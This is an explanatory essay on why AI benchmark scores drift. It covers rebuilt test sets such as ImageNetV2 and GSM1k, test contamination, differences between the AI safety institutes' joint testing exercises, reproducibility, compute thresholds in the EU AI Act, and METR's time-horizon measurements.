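| A new grader replaces a withdrawn one | Anchor drift | Scores now depend on another model's judgement |
| A benchmark's makers correct questions under the same name | Anchor drift | The test set itself is different |
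| Test questions leak | Meaning drift | A correct answer may show memory instead of ability |
| The best models approach the top score | Meaning drift | The test no longer separates them |

Withdrawing a model makes copy drift permanent, because nobody can compare the copies with the original any more. Withdrawal is not itself drift, because it does not change the model.

Faulty questions that nobody corrects also stay the same, but they cause meaning drift because they distort scores more as models improve. If a fifth of the official answers are wrong and models never match them, a model that can answer 30 per cent of the sound questions scores 24 per cent, a loss of 6 points. A model that can answer 90 per cent of them scores 72 per cent, a loss of 18 points.

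## Can a test be rebuilt from its description?

If a benchmark's published description worked as a specification, leaked questions would hardly matter. Its makers could discard the old questions, follow the description again, and get a new test on which every model scored about the same as before. The best laboratories can now reproduce the kilogram from its definition in this way, to within about 3 parts in 100 million.

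In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tried to rebuild the ImageNet test from its description. ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, had by then been a leading benchmark for image recognition for almost ten years.

### A second ImageNet

ImageNet's makers searched Flickr and similar sites for photos of a thousand kinds of object, such as goldfish and thrones. Many results showed something else, so the makers paid online workers to pick out the photos that showed the object, and kept those that a convincing majority picked.

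Recht and colleagues repeated these steps. They searched Flickr for photos uploaded at around the same time as the originals and showed them to workers in grids of 48, with instructions based on the original instructions. At least ten workers judged each photo, and its selection frequency was the share who picked it. The grids also contained some original ImageNet photos, to measure how often workers picked those. The researchers then chose ten new photos of each object to match the originals' selection frequencies. If 40 per cent of the original goldfish photos had selection frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones did too.

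Every model did worse on the new photos, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9 per cent to 72.2, and AlexNet, an influential early neural network, fell from 56.5 to 44.0. With 10,000 photos, chance could account for only about one point. But the ranking hardly changed. The best model on the old photos came third on the new ones, a fraction of a point behind the leader, and AlexNet stayed in 64th place. A straight line predicted the new scores well:

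new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2.

The latest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new photos than the older ones did. If the drop had come from developers spending years tuning their models to the old photos, the latest models, with the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues therefore concluded that the new photos were probably just harder, though they couldn't rule out a kind of tuning that had helped every model equally.

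To see how easily the difficulty could change, they chose two more sets from the same pool of photos:

| How they chose the photos | Average selection frequency | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Match the selection frequencies of the originals | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take photos that at least 70% of workers picked | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten most-picked photos of each object | 93% | +2.1 points |

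All three sets had correct labels, and on average more than 70 per cent of workers had picked each photo. Anyone rebuilding ImageNet from the phrase "a convincing majority" could justify using any of the three. But average scores differed by 14 points between the first set and the last, which is about the same as the gap between the best and worst neural networks that came after AlexNet.

### Ten clicks on a photo

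The first row of the table is puzzling because workers had picked the new photos slightly more often than the originals, 73 per cent of the time compared with 71, so the new photos should have been about as easy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the new photos had been poorly matched to the originals because ten workers give only a rough estimate of how clear a photo is.

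Here is an invented example. Suppose 90 per cent of people would pick a clear photo and 70 per cent would pick an unclear one. The original test has 800 clear photos and 200 unclear ones. The new pool from Flickr, which nobody has filtered yet, has 200 clear and 800 unclear. Ten workers judge each photo, and the researchers match photos that exactly nine of the ten picked. A clear photo gets nine picks about 39 per cent of the time, and an unclear one about 12 per cent of the time. The photos with nine picks are therefore:

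| Source | Clear | Unclear | Share that are clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 310 | 24 | 93% |
| New pool | 77 | 97 | 44% |

These photos all have the same selection frequency, but most of those from the new pool are unclear photos that workers happened to pick often. If a model recognises 80 per cent of clear photos and 60 per cent of unclear ones, it will score about 79 per cent on the matched originals and 69 per cent on the new photos, a ten-point drop even though it hasn't memorised anything. With a hundred workers per photo, the drop would nearly disappear, because an unclear photo would almost never get 90 picks.

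Engstrom and colleagues tested the explanation by showing both sets of photos to 40 new workers each. The workers picked the originals 85.2 per cent of the time and the new photos 80.7 per cent, so the new photos were less clear after all. They also repeated the original matching with only five workers' answers per photo, and the fall in scores grew from 12 points to 14, as one would expect if noise was causing the fall.

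After correcting for the noise, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. This estimate depends on a statistical model of how clear the photos are, but even their simplest correction, which they expected to remove too little of the noise's effect, left only 5.7 points unexplained. The corrected line had a slope of about 1, so the gaps between models were roughly the same on both sets.

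Recht and colleagues could not have found the problem by re-examining the answers they had used to choose the photos, because the problem came from chance in those same answers. Similarly, when BIPM checked its working standards against one another, it missed the mass they had all lost.

Selection frequency also depends on the workers. The original photos scored 71 per cent in the first study and 85 per cent in the second, which paid at least twice as much per grid and accepted only workers with a good record. A usable specification for ImageNet would therefore have to fix the pool of photos, the number of workers and how to recruit them. The published recipe described how to collect photos, but the test's difficulty depended on details that its makers had no reason to think important.

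### A thousand new sums

GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. To find out whether models had memorised it, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write a new version, GSM1k (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). They showed the writers three GSM8K problems at a time, asked for new ones with a given number of steps, and banned the use of chatbots. A second group solved every problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded any on which the two answers differed. They then removed more problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained, at a cost of about $150 each.

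The researchers checked the difficulty in several ways. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 of the new ones, so the new test may be slightly easier, though a group this small could miss a modest difference. Other people tried to pick out the one new problem among four old ones and succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers also tested models from before GSM8K, but this shows little because one of them, GPT-2, solved less than 1 per cent of either set.

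The results varied much more between models than they had on ImageNet:

| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4 | 90.0 | −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 71.9 | 73.5 | +1.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 |

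This time the ranking changed too. Math-Shepherd, a small model trained specially for mathematics, beat Claude 3 Opus by 2.4 points on the old problems and lost to it by 7 on the new ones. The harder photos had affected all the image models in much the same way, but only some of the language models had an unfair advantage on GSM8K.

Contamination explains part of that advantage. Scores tended to fall further for models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's wording, but Math-Shepherd's score fell a long way even though it wasn't especially likely to reproduce that wording. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training revealed the correct steps, even if it never included the problems themselves. Developers can also gain an advantage by training on similar problems, or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on the test.

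Even so, the largest change in any score came from the marking. The study's software took the last number in each response as the answer, but Claude 3 Opus often set out its responses differently from the examples. When people read the responses instead, for Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, the model scored 95.2 per cent rather than 82.4. A test rebuilt from a description that covered the questions perfectly but left out the marking rule could therefore still give a score that was off by about 13 points.

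### What later models do

Some later models still do worse on the new problems. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the SDAR-Chat models, which score up to 88.4 per cent on GSM8K, score between 2 and 7 per cent lower on GSM1k.

Larger models may have an advantage on an original test that their usual scores don't show. *Short-Path Prompting in LLMs* (2025) compared GSM8K with a revised version and found no gap in scores for Qwen 2.5 72B or Llama 3.1 70B when they could reason as usual, but a significant gap when they were told to answer without any reasoning. One plausible explanation is that these models have memorized some of the old answers but can usually work out the new ones when allowed to reason.

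GSM1k is no longer very informative about the best models. In January 2025 Scale AI retired the leaderboard, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 96.6 per cent. A faithful copy of a test is as easy as the original, so it saturates at about the same time.

A gap between old and new questions doesn't prove memorisation either. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the new questions might be harder in some way that nobody thought to match. It proposes training a simple program to guess which set a question comes from. If the program does little better than a coin toss, the matching probably worked. This would usefully supplement the test with human judges, because a program may detect patterns that people miss.

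### Questions on demand

Writing new questions by hand is slow and expensive, and the new set can leak like the old one. One alternative is to turn each question into a template and let a program change the details. GSM-Symbolic does this with GSM8K, changing the names and numbers but keeping the same arithmetic steps.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tried the new questions on three open models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. All six scores were within 10 points of those on GSM8K. That was close enough to show that reasoning helps, which was the study's purpose: reasoning added 54 to 68 points on GSM8K and 60 to 65 on the new questions. But a change of up to 10 points could be larger than any fall on GSM1k, and would be far too large for a rule with a cut-off at 60 per cent.

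Templates also cover only a narrow range of questions. Zhang and colleagues make this criticism of tests that vary only the numbers, and Saxon and colleagues conceded in 2024 that most automatically generated benchmarks were toy problems. The range is narrow partly because the program must produce the right answer, which is easy for arithmetic and much harder for a question about why a laboratory experiment failed.

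Language models can produce more varied questions, or reword old ones. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that rewording the questions in existing benchmarks changed models' scores but largely preserved their order. *EvalBuilder* (2026) has AI models build whole benchmarks and checks whether these rank other models as the original does, including models the builder was not allowed to test. This check doesn't compare the level of the scores, so a new benchmark could be 30 points harder for every model and still get a perfect score for its ranking.

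Another approach is to renew the test regularly. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) presents ArxivRollBench, which turns research papers into tasks such as putting passages in order or predicting what comes next. Its model rankings had a correlation of up to 0.70 with those of Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. With a correlation of 0.70, two rankings typically disagree on about one pair of models in four. Some disagreement is natural because the two tests measure different things, so comparing successive editions of the same test would be a better check.

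School competitions provide new questions every year without any help from AI researchers. Claude Mythos Preview scored 97.6 per cent on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.3 per cent. The exam took place after Mythos Preview's training data ended, and neither model can have memorised the problems. But the exam has only six problems, so one unusually hard problem could lower a score by up to 17 percentage points. Comparing scores from different years would require a way of linking the exams.

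### Anthropic's remix

The system card for Mythos Preview describes a check for contamination on CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. Anthropic had filtered the charts out of its training data but found that the data still contained most of the questions with their answers, so it rewrote 100 of the questions by hand. For instance, a question about the second-highest line on a chart might become one about the second-lowest.

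Mythos Preview, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals. Anthropic concluded that memorisation had probably added little to its model's score.

The card shows the scores only in a chart. *Section 6*, an online summary of the card, gives Mythos Preview's scores as 83.2 per cent on the original questions and 85.1 per cent on the new ones. If the 100 questions are a random sample, each score has a standard uncertainty of nearly 4 points, so the rise of about 2 points could easily be chance.

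The remix might also have been slightly easier, which would help explain why all three models improved. If it was 5 points easier and memorisation had added 3 points to scores on the original, scores would still have risen by 2. Anthropic describes the difficulty as approximately equal but reports no trial with human solvers like the one for GSM1k. The remix is good evidence against massive memorisation, which would have made scores fall sharply, but it can't rule out an advantage of a few points from memorisation.

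Anthropic couldn't make a fair remix of another benchmark, MMMU-Pro. Its questions come from sources such as university exams and textbooks, and many of the images were in the training data. Only a few questions, mainly about charts and figures, had obvious variants of equal difficulty. The company left the benchmark out of the card instead of reporting a score it couldn't check.

For the SWE-bench programming tests, it removed the problems that some model seemed most likely to have memorised, instead of replacing them. Removing these problems, 8 to 15 per cent of the total, reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. That lead had been 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, so Mythos Preview still ranked higher, though the size of its lead was less certain.

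### What a threshold needs

In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo argues that a benchmark can be a good compass without being a good certificate. A developer comparing two models needs only their order, but someone deciding whether a model is ready for release needs its score to be meaningful on its own. A developer who misreads a benchmark may waste a training run, while a regulator who misreads one may expose the public to a dangerous model.

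Different rules need different things from a rebuilt test:

| Rule | What the new test must preserve |
|---|---|
| Choose the better of two models | Their ranking |
| Exempt a model that is at most one point better than the reference model | The size of the gap between them |
| Require safeguards for any model that scores at least 60 per cent | The absolute score |

ImageNet shows how rebuilding a test can change the effect of a rule based on a fixed score. Suppose a regulator had required safeguards for any image model that scored at least 75 per cent. The best model scored 82.9 per cent on the original test, so it would have needed them. On the rebuilt test no model reached 75 per cent, so none would have needed safeguards, although the models were the same and their ranking had hardly changed.

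Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, is a more recent example. When Anthropic ran it with corrected tasks and longer time limits, Mythos Preview's score rose from 82 to 92.1 per cent and GPT-5.4's from 68.3 to 75.3 per cent. Mythos Preview still scored higher, but it would have reached a threshold of 90 per cent only on the revised test.

A rule that compares a new model with a reference model, like the one in the EU's Code of Practice, avoids some of this trouble because a harder test should lower both scores. But the Code allows only a negligible margin between the two models, and a new test can change the gap. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures, and the best model's lead over one using an older method grew from 12.8 points to 22.4. A new model that beat its reference by 0.8 points on the old pictures would typically have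 beaten it by about 1.4 points on the new ones, which would exceed a one-point margin.

AILuminate grades a chatbot by the ratio of its rule-breaking rate to the reference's, which can change even when the difference between the two rates stays the same. If the chatbot breaks the rules in 4 per cent of its responses and the reference in 2 per cent, the ratio is 2 and the grade is Fair. If new prompts add 3 percentage points to both rates, the ratio falls to 7/5, or 1.4, and the grade rises to Good.

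A regulator could try to adjust the threshold to the new test. On ImageNet this would have worked well, because the new scores plotted against the old ones lay close to a straight line, and 75 per cent on the old photos corresponds to about 63 on the new ones. It would not have worked on GSM1k. With a threshold of 80 per cent on GSM8K, Math-Shepherd would need safeguards and Claude 3 Haiku, with 78.5, would not. On the new problems Haiku scored 77.6 and Math-Shepherd 75.4, so any threshold low enough to cover Math-Shepherd would also cover Haiku.

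## Do different institutes get the same score from the same instructions?

A score can depend on who runs the test, even if the questions and the model stay the same. Metrologists use key comparisons, such as those of the kilogram experiments, to check for such differences between laboratories. The nearest equivalent in AI is a series of joint tests by government institutes. These institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members include the United States, the UK, Singapore and the EU.

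### Three scores for school arithmetic

In the first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Meta's open model Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Their scores still differed by more than 5 percentage points, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024).

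To find out why, the teams exchanged code and output logs and read the model's answers together. They had set different limits on the length of its answers, and their software picked out the final number in different ways. The model gets no marks for a question if it reaches the length limit halfway through a sum, or if the software fails to find its correct answer. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent.

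| Institute | GSM8K (%) | SQuAD2.0 (%) | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (first 89.9) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so Singapore's correction affected about 83 of them. The first figure means the model got one problem in ten wrong, and the second means it got about one in 26 wrong.

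The margins for GSM8K match the standard uncertainty expected if the 1,319 problems were drawn at random from all similar problems. All the institutes used the same problems, so this uncertainty is a poor guide to the gaps between their scores. The remaining gap between the UK and the US, 1.6 points or about 21 problems, more likely came from differences in procedure, such as the UK's different worked examples, or from randomness in the model's answers.

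SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension, and some of its questions have no answer in the passage. For this test, the teams deliberately wrote their own prompts, and the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7. The scoring rule rewards word overlap between the model's answer and the official one. If the official answer is "June 1066" and the model writes "in June 1066", it gets 80 per cent for that question. Detailed instructions about phrasing can therefore raise a model's score without improving its understanding of the passage.

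These results are old. Llama-3.1 405B dates from July 2024, and the institutes acknowledged at the time that both tests were probably saturated. However, any automated test still needs a length limit and a way to find the answer in the model's output.

### Sharing out the work

The institutes standardised more in their second exercise, in February 2025. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that they agreed on the prompts for the cybersecurity tests in advance, which saved time afterwards. But the UK ran both of the main cybersecurity tests, so there were no scores from a second institute to compare. Singapore ran safety tests in ten languages. Australia repeated the Chinese tests and Japan repeated the Japanese ones to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results, but the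 published summary gives no scores for these repeats.

The third exercise, later in 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models, called E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles. They began with the same settings, including a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts at each puzzle and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each institute then varied different settings, which was a good way to learn which settings matter but made it hard to tell whether the institutes agree.

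On Intercode, the easier set of 79 puzzles, the changes had these effects:

| Change | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Two alternative prompts | 67.5% fell to 62.0% and 62.8% | 56.5% fell to 55.6% and 50.8% |
| Temperature raised from 0.55 to 1.15 | Score fell by about two-fifths | Little change |
| Token limit doubled | Almost no change | Almost no change |

An analysis of all the runs found only one statistically significant effect, that of temperature on Model E. The drops of about 5 points with other prompts could be partly due to chance, but they would still matter to a developer with a threshold of 65 per cent.

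Temperature probably affected the two models differently because their other settings differed. Model F's sampling was limited to the 64 most probable tokens at each step, while Model E's had no such limit. Setting the temperature to 1.15 therefore allowed much more randomness in Model E than in Model F.

The other half of the exercise tested agents for fraud and leaks of private information. Singapore ran the 156 tasks in each language, and institutes judged whether the agents had behaved safely. Some of their annotators readily marked unclear cases as "not applicable", while others made themselves choose pass or fail. The pass rate counts passes as a share of all tasks. If one annotator sets aside 16 unclear tasks and another passes half of them, the second will report a pass rate 5 points higher for the same behaviour.

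Even the arithmetic varied between sections of the report. Canada's section gives Model A's pass rate in English as 57.1 per cent, and France's gives it as 60. France may have left out eight tasks that nobody could classify, since 89 passes would be 57.1 per cent of 156 tasks but 60.1 per cent of 148.

Smaller groups have continued this work. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) tested whether agents expose sensitive data during ordinary tasks. In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

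### What to write down

CAISI, the American institute within NIST, has drafted voluntary guidelines called NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

The network built on this draft in its first guidance for outside evaluators, published in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* asks them to decide what they want to measure before they choose a test, and to record:

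- the model's version, the company serving it and anything known about how that company runs it;
- the prompts, temperature and related settings, and how much reasoning the model may do;
- whether its safeguards were switched on;
- the version of the test code, the scoring rules and the number of attempts;
- complete logs of the model's answers and of any AI grader's verdicts.

These records would have made the causes of the pilot's GSM8K gap much easier to find. They would also have shown why temperature affected Models E and F differently.

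Evaluators also have to report how they combine several attempts at one task. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt, its average score is 30 per cent, but its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 97 per cent. This was an issue in the 2025 exercise, where Model F had mixed results on 57 per cent of the Intercode puzzles, solving each on some attempts and failing it on others.

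The network also recommends preregistration, which the teams in the 2024 pilot had already discussed. Evaluators write down the experiments they plan to run, draft the report and have both approved before they start work on the model. This makes it harder to choose a scoring rule after seeing which one gives the more convenient result.

### The same prompt or the best one?

Evaluators who keep good records still have to choose which prompt to use. The network advises them always to score models in the same way, but to decide whether the prompts should also be the same based on the purpose of the test.

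Suppose two models get these scores:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70% | 66% | 70% |
| Model Y | 60% | 74% | 74% |

A company building a product around prompt 1 should choose X. But a regulator who wants to know how much a criminal could get out of Y needs the score of 74, because the criminal can also try different prompts. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* takes the regulator's approach and requires developers to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could.

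The best performance an institute can get from a model depends on how hard it tries. The American team spent extra time improving its SQuAD2.0 prompt and scored 9.4 points higher than the UK team. Two institutes could both follow an instruction to get the best performance and reach different scores because one had more staff or a larger computing budget.

Choosing the prompt with the highest score can also inflate the result by chance. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts, and chance moves each score by about 2 points. The highest score will typically be almost 4 points above the model's real level. The network therefore asks evaluators to try prompts on one part of the test, typically 70 to 80 per cent of the questions, and to report the score on a separate part they have not looked at.

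This makes the final score less precise on a small test. If an evaluator has 200 questions and keeps 50 for the final score, the standard uncertainty of a 60 per cent score doubles from 3.5 to 6.9 points. But the network says these percentages are only a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of questions can keep plenty for the final score.

A sensible compromise would be to publish two scores, one with a common prompt and one with the best prompt found within a stated budget. The first would make institutes easier to compare, and the second would be more useful for safety decisions.

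### Reproducing a mistake

The Code requires evaluations to be reproducible, and defines this as getting consistent results with "the same input data, computational techniques, code, and model evaluation conditions". A developer can show reproducibility by, for example, having a third party repeat the test or giving the AI Office the data, the code and a description of the method.

Getting the same score with the same code is useful but fairly undemanding, because software that misreads a model's answers in one country will misread them in another. Metrologists set a higher standard for reproducibility, since their conditions include different places, operators and measuring systems. The kilogram experiments go further by comparing results from two very different methods.

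The hacking puzzles contained mistakes of this kind. In one Intercode puzzle, the instructions gave the name of the file to open as "encrypt.txt", but it was actually "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues found that this error directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another puzzle required a file from the internet that the test computer could not reach, and both models failed it every time. Any institute that ran the same puzzles on the same set-up would probably have got the same misleading results.

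The Code also asks for "internal validity", which includes freedom from faults in the method, and suggests repeating tests in different environments. Repeating tests this way could catch the missing internet file, but probably not the misnamed one. A stronger check would be for two teams to each write their own software from the same instructions, or to test the same ability with different tasks. Results from different tasks are harder to interpret because the tasks may differ in difficulty.

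### Debugging until everyone agrees

Suppose a model's correct score on a test is 92 per cent. Two institutes use software that marks too generously, and both get 96. A third gets 90 because its length limit cuts off some answers. It assumes it is at fault, raises the limit and gets 92. It is still 4 points below the others, so it adopts their marking software and gets 96 too. All three now agree, so none of them has a reason to look for the mistake in the software.

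The 2024 pilot probably didn't go wrong like this. The teams traced the gap to specific faults, and cutting the model off before it finishes a sum is a fault regardless of what the other institutes scored. But they published an initial score only for Singapore, so readers can't tell whether the other two scores also changed.

The Code might encourage evaluators to look harder for bugs that lower a model's score than for bugs that raise it. It requires developers to give evaluators enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is, but it has no matching requirement for bugs that make a model look more capable. This imbalance is cautious when a high score leads to extra safeguards, but less so when the model serves as a safe reference.

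Checking against published scores creates a similar pressure. The network recommends these checks to detect when a host is serving a degraded copy of a model, and suggests using a small exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions. That is too few to be much use, because if the model's accuracy fell from 80 to 60 per cent, it would on average answer only one fewer question correctly out of five. A larger set would work better, but evaluators might then keep adjusting their methods until they matched the developer's score.

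Mistakes can go unnoticed even when many institutes are involved. The detailed results of the 2025 exercise show that higher temperatures hurt Model E, but the same report's list of key findings names Model F. The summary on UK AISI's website, *International joint testing exercise*, repeats the apparent mix-up.

Blind submission would make it harder for institutes to drift towards one another's results. Each would send its score, uncertainty, settings and code to a coordinator before seeing anyone else's. If one score looked odd, the coordinator could ask that institute to check its work without revealing whether the score was too high or too low. The CIPM's guidelines for key comparisons already contain this rule. The institutes could then debug together, as they did in 2024, provided they published the first scores alongside the corrected ones.

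The spread of the first scores would show how well the written instructions work without help from the other teams. A regulator would want to know this before relying on a test by a single outside evaluator, who has no other team's logs to compare with their own.

The 2025 exercise already used a mild form of blinding. Its organisers kept the AI judges' verdicts off the human annotators' main sheet to avoid influencing them. The two AI judges disagreed with the annotators on about 23 and 28 per cent of tasks on average. Some of those disagreements might not have appeared if the annotators had read the AI verdicts first.

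Other recent projects use "blind" in a different sense. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* (PYMNTS) describes a programme that keeps test data hidden from models before the test. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmark results for proprietary models. Hiding the questions would not stop institutes from adjusting their results after seeing one another's scores.

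Blind submission can't expose a mistake that every institute receives with the test. If three institutes had submitted their Intercode scores blind, all three would still have sent their agents looking for "encrypt.txt". To find the mistake, somebody would have had to read the logs of the failed attempts or write a new version of the puzzle.

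## Is there a constant that AI capability could be tied to?

If institutes could measure capability from something in nature, as NRC, NIST and PTB measure mass, a misnamed file in one puzzle would not distort all their results at once. The Planck constant makes this possible for mass. It does not change and is the same for everyone, so no laboratory has to get a sample of it from another. Well-tested theory also links it to mass, for example through the equation of the Kibble balance. That link matters as much as the constancy, because the speed of light is just as constant but is not enough on its own to measure mass.

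Regulators and researchers have tried to tie AI capability to computation, to human working time and to mathematical complexity.

### Counting operations

The EU's AI Act uses computation. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. For an ordinary language model, a common approximation is

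operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where the parameters are the model's weights. Meta trained Llama-3.1 405B, the model in the institutes' first joint test, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold. Anyone with the developer's records could repeat this sum and get the same answer.

An addition will be the same in 2040 as it is today, but developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computation, so the link between computation and capability keeps changing. Based on about a decade of language models, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁵-operation model two years later with about an eighth of the computation.

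That rate may be out of date. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. This estimate covers more than training methods, because a company can also make progress by using more computation. But if methods did start improving twice as fast, the halving time would be about four months.

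| Halving time | Gain in efficiency after two years | Operations needed to match an old 10²⁵ model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 3.3 times | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 8 months | 8 times | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 months | 28 times | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| 4 months | 64 times | 1.6 × 10²³ |

This is meaning drift, as with the tax exemption that stays at $10,000 for forty years. On the eight-month figure, a model trained with just under the threshold amount of compute today could be as capable as one that would have needed almost eight times as much two years ago. If the threshold was originally set where models became dangerous, dangerous models now fall below it.

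The Act allows the European Commission to change the threshold as methods improve, and to designate models that fall below it. But the Commission can't work out a new threshold from the definition of an operation. It would have to test models trained by old and new methods to see how much computation each needs for the same result. The threshold would then depend on benchmarks, which the constant was supposed to replace.

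The count also leaves out the computation a model uses after training, such as when it writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering or tries a problem many times. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people only about three minutes. The model's training was the same as when it reasons at length.

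Counting this extra computation wouldn't help much. A model with 100 billion parameters uses roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to write a million tokens, a fifty-millionth of 10²⁵. That is negligible compared with the computation used in training, but it may determine whether the model solves the problem.

Computation is still useful as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test, and leaked test questions can't distort it.

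### Hours of human work

METR measures AI models in units of human working time. It gives the same tasks, mostly in software, to people and to models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks at which the model should succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on tasks the models can do.

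To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time a human takes, in minutes. α is higher for better models, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50 per cent chance of success the left side is zero, so the 50 per cent horizon is 2^(α/β). For a model with α = 7 and β = 1, that is 128 minutes. Its 80 per cent horizon is about 49 minutes, because the model succeeds more often on shorter tasks.

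This is almost the same curve that Epoch AI uses for its index. Epoch AI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores, while METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so METR's scale doesn't need a model as an anchor. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call this use of an outside scale the method's key idea.

METR times professionals who have about five years' experience on average. It asks them to work as fast as they can and typically gets about four attempts at each task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. Because these people come to each task with little background, METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the project would probably be quicker. METR had no usable timings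 for 29 per cent of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and relied on an expert's value instead.

Leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger's reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that accounting for the failures raises models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The choice of people could matter more. If METR's engineers were all too fast or too slow by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

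The rate of progress is much more robust. It changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the reanalysis, because doubling all the human times would double every model's horizon and leave the growth rate the same. Another institute that hired its own engineers would therefore probably find the same trend, even if its horizons were twice as long as METR's.

### A new set of tasks

The horizon also depends on which tasks METR includes. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its task set. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. Some horizons changed considerably:

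| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of these changes are within the wide uncertainties METR had given for the old figures. But estimates for older models mostly fell and those for newer models rose, widening the gap between them. GPT-5's horizon used to be 26 times that of the first GPT-4 in the table, and is now 61 times. Measured on the new tasks, horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on the old ones.

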